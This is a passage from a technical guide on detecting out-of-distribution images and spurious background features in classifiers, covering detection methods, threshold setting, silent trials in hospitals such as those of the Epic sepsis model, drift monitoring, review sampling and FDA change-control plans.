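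The pooled score covers 95,000 valid images, of which 45,000 were ordinary and 50,000 were shifted, so the gain on the shifted ones can be partly worked out. Without AugMix, SHE scored 73.78% on the ordinary images, so it must have scored about 50%, or chance, on the shifted ones. Even if SHE with AugMix had scored 82.16% on the ordinary images, the best near-OOD score of any method in the comparison, it would have scored about 58% on the shifted ones. AugMix therefore raised SHE's score on shifted images by at least eight points, from roughly chance.

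AugMix also improved the classifier. The reported accuracies imply that the classifier was right on about 39% of the shifted images with AugMix and 35% without it. Few of the other methods in this section offer both benefits. Augmentation can also be used without knowing what the spurious feature is.

AugMix did not always help. SHE's AUROC on far-OOD classes hardly changed with it (83.04% to 83.06%) and fell to 76.68% with RandAugment, another common method. None of these augmentations puts an object on a new background, so a developer who can cut out the objects should add the background replacements described earlier and then measure the detector again.

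### Learning from unlabelled images in use

Once a system is running, it receives images from the new domain, although nobody has labelled them. SCONE, which Bai, Canal and colleagues introduced in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), trains the classifier and the detector on a mixture of three kinds:

P_unlabelled = (1 − a − b) × P_ordinary + a × P_shifted + b × P_new,

where a is the share of known classes with covariate shift and b the share of new classes. The developer does not have to know a or b.

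An earlier method, WOODS, trains the detector to refuse as many unlabelled images as possible while still accepting most of the labelled ones, which can lead it to refuse valid but unusual images. If 1,000 unlabelled images include 200 birds on new backgrounds and 100 boats, refusing all the birds improves the objective twice as much as refusing all the boats. SCONE adds a margin that requires labelled images to have an energy well inside the accepted range. Shifted images with similar features then tend to move into that range too.

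The margin helps only if, in the features the network learns, a gull in a forest is closer to the training birds than a boat is. In the two-feature example from the section on detector failures, the boat was much closer. Bai and colleagues measured both detection of new classes and accuracy on shifted images, but they measured that accuracy before the detector refused any images, so it does not show how many shifted images the detector would accept.

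A successor, AHA (2024), has people label a few of the unlabelled images. It chooses images from the range of scores where shifted known objects and new objects are about equally common, because labels are most informative there. This seems a better use of deployment data where labelling is affordable, because it replaces an assumption about distances with direct evidence. Both methods adapt to a domain after the system has reached it, so neither helps with the first images from a new hospital.

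### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models allow a detector to describe what it should refuse. CLIP and similar models turn an image into a vector h and a word into a vector v, and the product h·v is larger when the two match. NegLabel, a method from 2024, compares the image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of "negative" words, chosen from a dictionary because they are unlike those names. The score is

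S = (sum of exp(h·v/τ) over known words) / (the same sum over known and negative words),

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to a good match. The detector refuses an image when S is low.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) finds the known words without a list of classes. It groups the training images into 4,000 clusters by appearance and, for each cluster, keeps the word that is the best match for the most images. It treats all the other words in a dictionary of about 79,000 as negative.

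They tested the detector separately on ordinary and shifted versions of ImageNet, which avoids the problem of pooling. The new classes came from the same six collections each time. The table also shows NegLabel with 40,000 negative words, which Adaloglou and colleagues chose because it worked better than the original 10,000.

| Images to accept | AUROC, NegLabel | AUROC, ClusterMine | New-class images ClusterMine accepts at the 95% threshold |
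|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 92.3% | 94.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | 93.1% | 92.5% | 30.9% |
| Renditions | 91.7% | 90.8% | 37.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 86.3% | 88.9% | 49.2% |

These scores are far higher than those of ordinary ImageNet networks, which were below 50% on sketches and renditions, although the new classes were partly different. Much of the improvement is probably due to the model, since its web training images likely include many sketches. With the same model, softmax probability over the class names already scored 92.5% on ordinary photographs. With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine accepted 67.7% of a set of textures at the 95% threshold.

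The last column overstates how well a detector with a fixed threshold would work. It uses a new threshold for each row, set to accept 95% of the sketches in one row and 95% of the corrupted photographs in another. A developer who sets the threshold on ordinary photographs would reject more than 5% of the sketches if sketches score lower than those photographs, and the table does not show how many more.

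Backgrounds can also mislead word-based scores. Suppose "gull" is a known word and "bamboo" a negative one, and a picture of a gull in a bamboo forest matches both equally well. If no other word matches, S is 50%, even though the model has recognised the bird. A developer can reduce this risk by removing words for scenery from the negative list. With ClusterMine, a developer can also check the list of known words, because a cluster of pictures dominated by lakes could add "lake" to it and make the detector accept pictures of empty lakes.

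### Checking the parts of an object

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoOD, a method that compares the parts of an object with a description of its class. A language model lists visible parts for each class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CLIP then locates each part in the image, and the system blurs everything else. One score measures how well the parts match their names. Another measures how closely their arrangement matches that in training images, so the method can flag a cup whose handle is on the inside. The final score is a weighted sum of the two.

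The results suggest that most of the gain does not come from blurring the surroundings, although blurring should make the detector less sensitive to them. A faster version uses the same part names on the whole image, without locating or blurring anything. The table shows the share of new-class images each detector accepts at the 95% threshold. CUB is a set of bird photographs in which about half the species were known.

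| Detector | ImageNet | CUB | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability over class names | 37.6% | 73.0% | 89 |
| Part names, whole image | 17.9% | 31.7% | 85 |
| Full CoOD | 18.6% | 22.7% | 1.5 |

On ImageNet, the part names alone did slightly better than the full method at this threshold. On the bird species, locating the parts improved results further, but the full method was almost sixty times slower than softmax probability.

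A detector can also score better on the ImageNet tests by refusing pictures that contain known objects, which are valid inputs. Places was one of the four collections it was supposed to refuse, but Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of the Places benchmark overlaps in meaning with ImageNet's classes.

Liu and colleagues also tested tolerance. They used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from odd angles and in cluttered rooms, as a set of images that a detector should accept. They report that CoOD remained competitive while most other detectors became noticeably worse. ObjectNet comes closer than sketches to testing backgrounds, though it also changes viewpoint, scale and visibility. Objects with hidden parts are a particular risk for CoOD, because the missing parts lower the object's score even when the visible parts are enough to identify the class.

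### Several prototypes for each class

A distance detector that stores one average per class, called a prototype, places it near the common backgrounds. SPROD, from Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds prototypes for the unusual ones in three steps:

1. Average the features of each class, using a pretrained network without further training, and classify every training image by its nearest average.
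2. Within each class, compute one prototype from the correctly classified images and one from each set of images mistaken for the same other class.
3. Reassign the images of each class to their nearest prototype and recompute the averages.

The detector then scores a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

Suppose shape is scored 0 for waterbirds and 3 for landbirds, and background is scored 0 for water and 4 for land. If 95% of each class appears on its usual background, the waterbird average is at (0, 0.2) and the landbird average is at (3, 3.8). A waterbird on land, at (0, 4), is 3.8 from the waterbird average but 3.0 from the landbird average, so the first step misclassifies it. The second step gives such birds their own prototype at (0, 4), which reduces their distance to the nearest waterbird prototype to zero.

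If the network separates the shapes better, with landbirds at 6, the same bird is nearer to the waterbirds and the first step classifies it correctly. It then gets no prototype of its own, so its distance stays at about 3.8. The method can therefore fail to help with gulls because the network recognises them well. A background that never occurred in training gets no prototype in either case.

The main experiments tested detectors on new objects with familiar spurious features. SPROD had an average AUROC of 85.0% over five datasets, and the best of the 11 other detectors, the nearest-neighbour score, had 80.3%. SPROD's performance varied widely between datasets. At the 95% threshold, it accepted 4.7% of empty landscapes on Waterbirds but 93.7% of the bald men in a dataset where hair colour was the class.

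These results do not establish how reliably a detector would accept valid inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector accepted only 4.8% of the same landscapes, but in the ImageNet experiments described earlier, a nearest-neighbour detector discarded most of the correct answers on renditions. Although the networks, datasets and thresholds differed, a score that is good at rejecting new objects on old backgrounds can also wrongly reject known objects that look unusual.

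When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the whole network on Waterbirds, detection generally became worse, especially for scores based on features. Whichever score a developer prefers, they can keep an unchanged copy of the pretrained network for the detector and train a separate one to classify.

### Outliers that keep the background

Ordinary outlier exposure improved detection but made a classifier less accurate under covariate shift. It uses pictures of unrelated things, whose backgrounds usually differ from those of the known classes, so the network can learn to treat an unusual background as a sign of a new object. Some methods avoid this by making outliers from the training images. In *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Kim, Kong and colleagues find the region that matters most for the class, fill it in from the surrounding background,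 and train a network to reject the result.

If every bird picture produces one such outlier, each background occurs equally often among the images to accept and the images to refuse. The background then can't distinguish the two groups, so the detector has to rely on the bird. This should reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals on backgrounds in the training set, but it doesn't guarantee the same for new backgrounds.

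The network may learn to recognise retouched regions and use them as a clue. A developer can guard against this by retouching a patch of background in the valid images too. At test time, if the detector refuses many images of birds in which only a patch of sky was retouched, it has learned to detect editing.

### Telling the two kinds of shift apart

Separate scores for style and content let the system respond differently to a strange style and a strange object, which a single score would treat alike. The style term in SEM, log p(x_n), shows that this is feasible. On the standard digit test, where every valid image came from the training source, this term alone reached an AUROC of at least 99.7% on all six collections of new images. Its AUROC fell to about 70% once digits in other styles counted as valid, so it contained hardly any information about what the images showed.

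A developer could use a style score only to trigger warnings and use a separate content score to decide which images to refuse. The classifier would then still classify an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, but with a note that the style is new. It would refuse an image with unfamiliar content whatever its style. The developer could also use the warnings to collect unusual valid images for later training.

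Testing such a system requires data in which style and class vary separately. ImageNet-FS-X, a benchmark by Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), is a step towards this. It divides ImageNet's own classes into known ones and new ones that are close in meaning, so that a detector cannot use an image's source to tell them apart, and it adds images with covariate shift. Recent CLIP-based detectors all struggled on it or its companion benchmarks, and none was consistently the best.

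The same design works for a developer's own data, with four sets of images:

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | accept | accept |
| New class | refuse | refuse |

Comparing the two columns of the first row measures tolerance of unusual backgrounds. If a detector ignores the background, then half the time it ranks a random image from one cell above a random image from the other, which gives an AUROC of 50%. Comparing the rows within one column measures how well the detector recognises new objects, and here the AUROC should be close to 100%. A pooled score mixes these comparisons, so it can improve when only one of them does.

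### Choosing a detector

The published tests cover valid unusual images unevenly, and few of them change only the background.

| Method | What the developer needs | Valid unusual images in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, with NURD's penalty for distance scores | Each image's background, or its border as a substitute | Birds on mismatched backgrounds, pooled with the rest |
| SEM | Fine-tuning on blended images | Other image sources, pooled with ordinary images |
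| AugMix with SHE | Retraining | Corrupted, restyled and newly collected images, pooled |
| SCONE | Unlabelled images from the new domain | Shifted images, for the classifier's accuracy |
| ClusterMine | A large vision-language model and a dictionary | Five shifted collections, each scored separately |
| CoOD | A vision-language model and a list of parts | Familiar objects in cluttered rooms and from odd angles |
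| SPROD | Pretrained features and class labels | Not scored separately |

A developer therefore has to compare the candidates on local data. Softmax probability is the right place to start, because it best separated correct answers from everything else in the ImageNet experiments. The classifier should already have had the robust training described earlier.

The next step is to set the threshold on validation images that include unusual backgrounds. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the images pooled together can still reject most of a small group, so it is safer to find the threshold that gives the required coverage in each group and use the most lenient one. Suppose each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 3 for birds on usual backgrounds, 2 for birds on unusual backgrounds and 0 for new objects.

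| Threshold | Accepted, usual backgrounds | Accepted, unusual backgrounds | Accepted, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36, for 95% of usual backgrounds | 95% | 74% | 9% |
| 0.72, for 90% of unusual backgrounds | 99% | 90% | 24% |

The lower threshold treats valid inputs more fairly but also accepts more new objects. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weight given to each error in the requirement. If it is not, the developer needs a better score, because moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

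Before trying a more complex score, the developer should list the inputs that the system will predictably receive but should not classify. For a camera trap, these include empty frames, people and vehicles. For a hospital, they include side views and X-rays of hands. Where examples are available, an extra class for them is likely to be more reliable than a general detector, although it may not recognise anything outside the list. The examples need the same range of backgrounds as the known classes. If most of the empty frames come from one camera in a forest, the classifier may learn to label every bird in that forest "empty". Training on these examples can also reduce accuracy on unseen domains, so the developer has to measure it again afterwards.

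A more complex detector then has to give more correct answers than this system in each group. For a fair comparison, both should refuse the same share of new-class images, say 80%, and be tested on the same valid images. Only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, among correctly classified waterbirds on land, the new detector accepts nine images that softmax probability refuses and refuses three that softmax probability accepts. If each detector were equally likely to win each disagreement, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 7% of the time, so the developer should collect more images of that group before accepting the extra cost and slower response.

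## Releasing the system and monitoring it in use

A system that passes every test on data from held-out hospitals can still fail at a new hospital. The most direct check is to run it at the new hospital for a while without letting anyone act on its outputs. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care.

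### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that uses patient records to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model has no separate detector. Epic developed it on data from three health-care organisations, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the data used to develop it. The model's AUROC was 63% over 38,455 hospitalisations. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the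 2,552 patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the disagreement came from the definition of the label. Epic had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the chest tube in the earlier X-ray example, an antibiotic order predicts a diagnosis that somebody has already suspected. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 87% using every score up to discharge. It fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 47%, slightly worse than chance, using only scores from before clinicians had ordered relevant tests or treatment. Early scores also draw on less data, which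 may explain part of the drop.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that development began in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and that Epic switched to an international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train the new version on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had trained it on their own records. Its AUROC was between 82% and 92%, and it beat the old version at every site.

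Even so, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals validate the new version locally too. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the old one.

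### Running a silent trial

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of the new version before their hospitals decided whether to use it. They trained it on about 250,000 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, then ran it on patients for over five months with the scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUROC was 89% over 198,494 encounters. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 90% in emergency departments but only 76% in intensive care.

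At one candidate threshold, the model would have flagged 21% of encounters, and 11.4% of those flagged had sepsis. Under two other accepted definitions of sepsis, that share was 6.8% and 5.9%. A hospital should set the definition of a correct label before the trial starts, so that it can't later pick the one that gives the best result.

The trial of the X-ray classifier should record its answer even when the detector refuses the image, so that correct answers among the refusals can be counted. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also counting how often a model receives data from patients it does not support. That count gives the number of new-class inputs, which determines whether the detector saves work.

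The smallest group determines how long the trial must last. Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, and 3% are taken on a portable machine and show an enlarged heart in a patient with a pacemaker. The specification requires 59 answered images without an error in that group. At 90% coverage, the trial needs about 66 images from the group, which take 22 days to collect. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98% would classify 59 images without an error only 30% of the time, so the hospital should plan for a longer trial.

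A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the outputs. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it cannot directly establish a reduction in pathologists' workload. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) points out that hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials.

### Release, restricted use or further training

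After the trial, the developer compares each group's coverage and selective accuracy with the written minimums. The result may support different decisions:

| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every group clears its minimums, allowing for sampling error | Release with the classifier and threshold frozen |
| Some intervals are too wide to tell | Extend the trial |
| Images from portable machines have too little coverage, and all other groups pass | Use the system only on images from fixed machines |
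| The classifier misses too many enlarged hearts on every machine | Train further |

Restricted use works only if the hospital can recognise the excluded group before the classifier runs. The image file usually records which machine took the image, so software can send images from portable machines straight to a radiologist. The hospital cannot exclude patients with enlarged hearts in this way, because it uses the classifier to identify them.

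A trial can also guide the system's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system whose silent run informed its configuration and safety documents. If a hospital uses images from the trial to adjust the threshold or retrain the system, those images no longer provide an independent test, so the hospital needs a second, later set.

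### Tests for a change in the inputs

After release, labels may take weeks to arrive, but a drift test can use the inputs immediately. It compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the images from the silent trial, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The test can compare a simple property such as brightness, or the network's internal features. Another version trains a second network to distinguish recent images from reference images and raises an alarm if that network succeeds.

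These tests measure whether the inputs have changed, not whether the classifier has become less accurate. Zech and colleagues' network identified which hospital more than 99.9% of X-rays came from, so such a test would raise an alarm at almost every new hospital, however accurate the classifier was there.

Whether a test detects a change also depends on the number of images. Suppose a software update raises average brightness by 0.05 standard deviations, which is probably harmless. With 10,000 images in each set, the difference is 3.5 standard errors, and the test will usually raise an alarm. With 200 in each set, it is half a standard error, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it about 8% of the time. A developer should therefore decide how large a change matters rather than rely on statistical significance alone.

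A drift test can also miss a change that greatly reduces accuracy. In the two-clue example, half of the birds are waterbirds, half of the backgrounds are water, and half of the shapes are those of waterbirds, in both the training domain and the new one. The classifier also answers "waterbird" half of the time in both. A test that examines each of these separately finds no change, although accuracy has fallen from 95% to 10%. A test that examines the two clues together would find that they agree on 18% of images instead of 86%. No test of the inputs can detect a change in the labels alone, as when a hospital adopts a new cutoff for an enlarged heart.

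### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier's confidence is realistic, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A developer can calculate that average every day without any labels. For the two-clue classifier, confidence is 99.4% when the clues agree and 67.9% when they conflict, so the estimates are:

- training domain: 0.86 × 99.4% + 0.14 × 67.9% = 95%, which is correct
- new domain: 0.18 × 99.4% + 0.82 × 67.9% = 74%, when the true accuracy is 10%

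The estimate falls, so it gives some warning, but it is wrong by 64 points. A classifier that used only the background would give no warning, because it would be 95% confident about every image in both domains. Recalibrating on old data would not help, because the confidence is already exactly right on that data.

Another estimate uses the agreement between two classifiers. If each is right with probability p on a two-class task and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

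p² + (1 − p)²

of inputs. An agreement of 82% then implies that p is 90%. But it is equally consistent with 10%, because the formula gives the same result when p and 1 − p change places. The developer would normally assume the higher value, and a reversed correlation is exactly the case in which that assumption fails. Errors are also rarely independent. Two classifiers that both follow the background agree on every image, right or wrong.

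Agreement between classifiers is more useful when they rely on different features. If one used the background and the other used the shape, they would agree far less often after the change. The developer would still need a reason to trust the shape more than the background, and the audit and contrastive tests can provide one.

### Refusal and alert rates

Refusal rates are easy to monitor and show how often users get no answer. The developer should track them for each hospital and machine, because an overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. The true class is unknown at this stage, so coverage by class can't be measured until labels are available.

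A rise in the refusal rate may mean that the system is receiving more images it ought to refuse, or that it is refusing more valid ones. A steady rate can also be misleading, because a classifier that used only the background, with 95% confidence, would refuse nothing before or after the correlation between background and label reversed.

Hospitals met the same ambiguity with the old Epic model's alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations. Even if none of the missing patients would have had alerts, this fall would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise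 could reflect sicker patients or a less accurate model, and the study did not measure accuracy. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Pausing them was reasonable even if the alerts were correct, because staff could not keep up with them.

### Choosing which inputs to review

A team can check whether the system answers and refuses correctly only by labelling some of its inputs, and it has to choose which ones. Suppose the system receives 10,000 inputs a week and its detector refuses 10% of them. The classifier answers 5% of the other 9,000 wrongly, which makes 450 errors. Half of the 1,000 refused inputs are valid, and the classifier would have labelled them correctly. The team would miss the 450 errors if it reviewed only refusals, and the 500 unnecessary refusals if it reviewed only answers.

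With 200 labels a week, the team could sample in proportion to traffic or take equal numbers from both sides. The last three columns give 95% margins of error in percentage points. "Handled wrongly" counts wrong answers and discarded correct ones, which together make up 9.5% of traffic.

| Answered and refused inputs sampled | Error rate among answers | Correct answers among refusals | Share of all inputs handled wrongly |
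|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20 (proportional) | ±3.2 | ±21.9 | ±3.6 |
| 100 and 100 (equal) | ±4.3 | ±9.8 | ±4.0 |
| 159 and 41 (best for the last column) | ±3.4 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |

A single week of proportional sampling gives almost no information about the refusals, since a true share of 50% could easily appear as 30% or 70%. Equal sampling more than halves that margin and widens the margin on the error rate among answers by about one point, so it is the better choice while the developer is still unsure of the detector. After four weeks at stable rates, the margins under equal sampling halve to about 5 points for the refusals and 2 for the error rate among answers. Once the refusals are well understood, the developer can move labels back to the answered inputs.

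Because the two sides are sampled equally, the team needs to weight each by its share of traffic when combining them. Refusals make up 10% of traffic but half of the 200 labels, so without weighting the labels would contain about 55 mistakes, or 27.5%. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. Small hospitals and rare machines each need their own minimum number of labels, weighted the same way.

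Having reviewers label the inputs on which the classifier is least confident can find errors quickly, but it gives a biased estimate of the error rate and misses errors the classifier makes with high confidence. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing inputs to label, treating finding errors, estimating accuracy and guiding retraining as separate goals. They recommend choosing a diverse set of inputs to estimate accuracy. For a check against a written minimum, random sampling within each group has the advantage of a margin of error that is easy to calculate. A developer can have a few extra low-confidence inputs labelled to look for errors and leave them out of the estimate.

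Reviewers should not see the classifier's answer or know whether the system refused the input, because either could influence the label. Labels taken from ordinary hospital records carry a similar risk. Wong and colleagues (2026) warn that sepsis alerts may lead clinicians to order more antibiotics and cultures. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could appear more accurate than it is.

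### Retraining on refused inputs

Valid inputs that the classifier refused are useful training data because they show what the original data lacked, but they can also introduce a new spurious correlation. Suppose the classifier refuses 300 photographs of birds in snow during its first winter, and 270 of them show waterbirds. If the original data contained no snow, a classifier trained on the additions could learn that snow indicates a waterbird. The developer should look for more landbirds in snow, including among the inputs the classifier answered, or balance the classes within the snow photographs.

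The developer should keep part of each random review sample out of training and use it for testing. Retraining changes the features and the confidence values, so the old threshold may no longer give the required coverage. The developer then has to set a new threshold and repeat the checks for every group, including those at hospitals where nothing had gone wrong.

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

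Test-time adaptation automatically updates a classifier using the unlabelled inputs it receives. One common form treats the classifier's own answers as labels and trains on them. Another adjusts the parameters to make the answers more confident. Both can help when most answers are already right, for example after a small change in image quality.

Adapting a classifier by training it on its own answers can make matters worse when a correlation reverses. In the new domain of the two-clue example, the classifier's answers always match the background and 90% of them are wrong, so training on them strengthens the background rule. Using only confident answers does not solve this, because the classifier is confident when both clues agree, and those answers are wrong half the time. Adaptation would also push the average confidence towards 100%, so an accuracy estimate based on confidence would rise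 while the true accuracy stayed at 10%.

Automatic updates also mean that the classifier in use is no longer the one that passed the silent trial. It is safer to keep the tested version in use and adapt a copy. The developer compares the two on the week's labelled sample and replaces the old version only if the copy meets the minimum in every group. Updates take effect more slowly this way, but faults in the copy don't affect patients while it is being tested.

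### Change-control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and a later change to a device can require another application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer have certain changes reviewed in advance. In December 2024, the FDA first finalised its guidance on such plans for devices that use AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024), and it issued the current version in August 2025.

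The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the application, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

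A plan for the X-ray classifier might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain up to four times a year on newly labelled X-rays, including refused valid ones. Reset the threshold after each retraining. |
| Methods | Keep the test hospitals out of training. Require every group to meet the specification and pass the contrastive tests. Run the new version silently beside the old one, and keep the old one ready to restore. |
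| Impact | Identify groups that could lose accuracy or coverage, and state how the manufacturer would detect the loss. |

A manufacturer that wanted automatic adaptation would have to explain how it would validate each update, which is difficult without labels. Extending the classifier to children's X-rays would change its purpose and fall outside this plan, so the manufacturer would probably need a new application.
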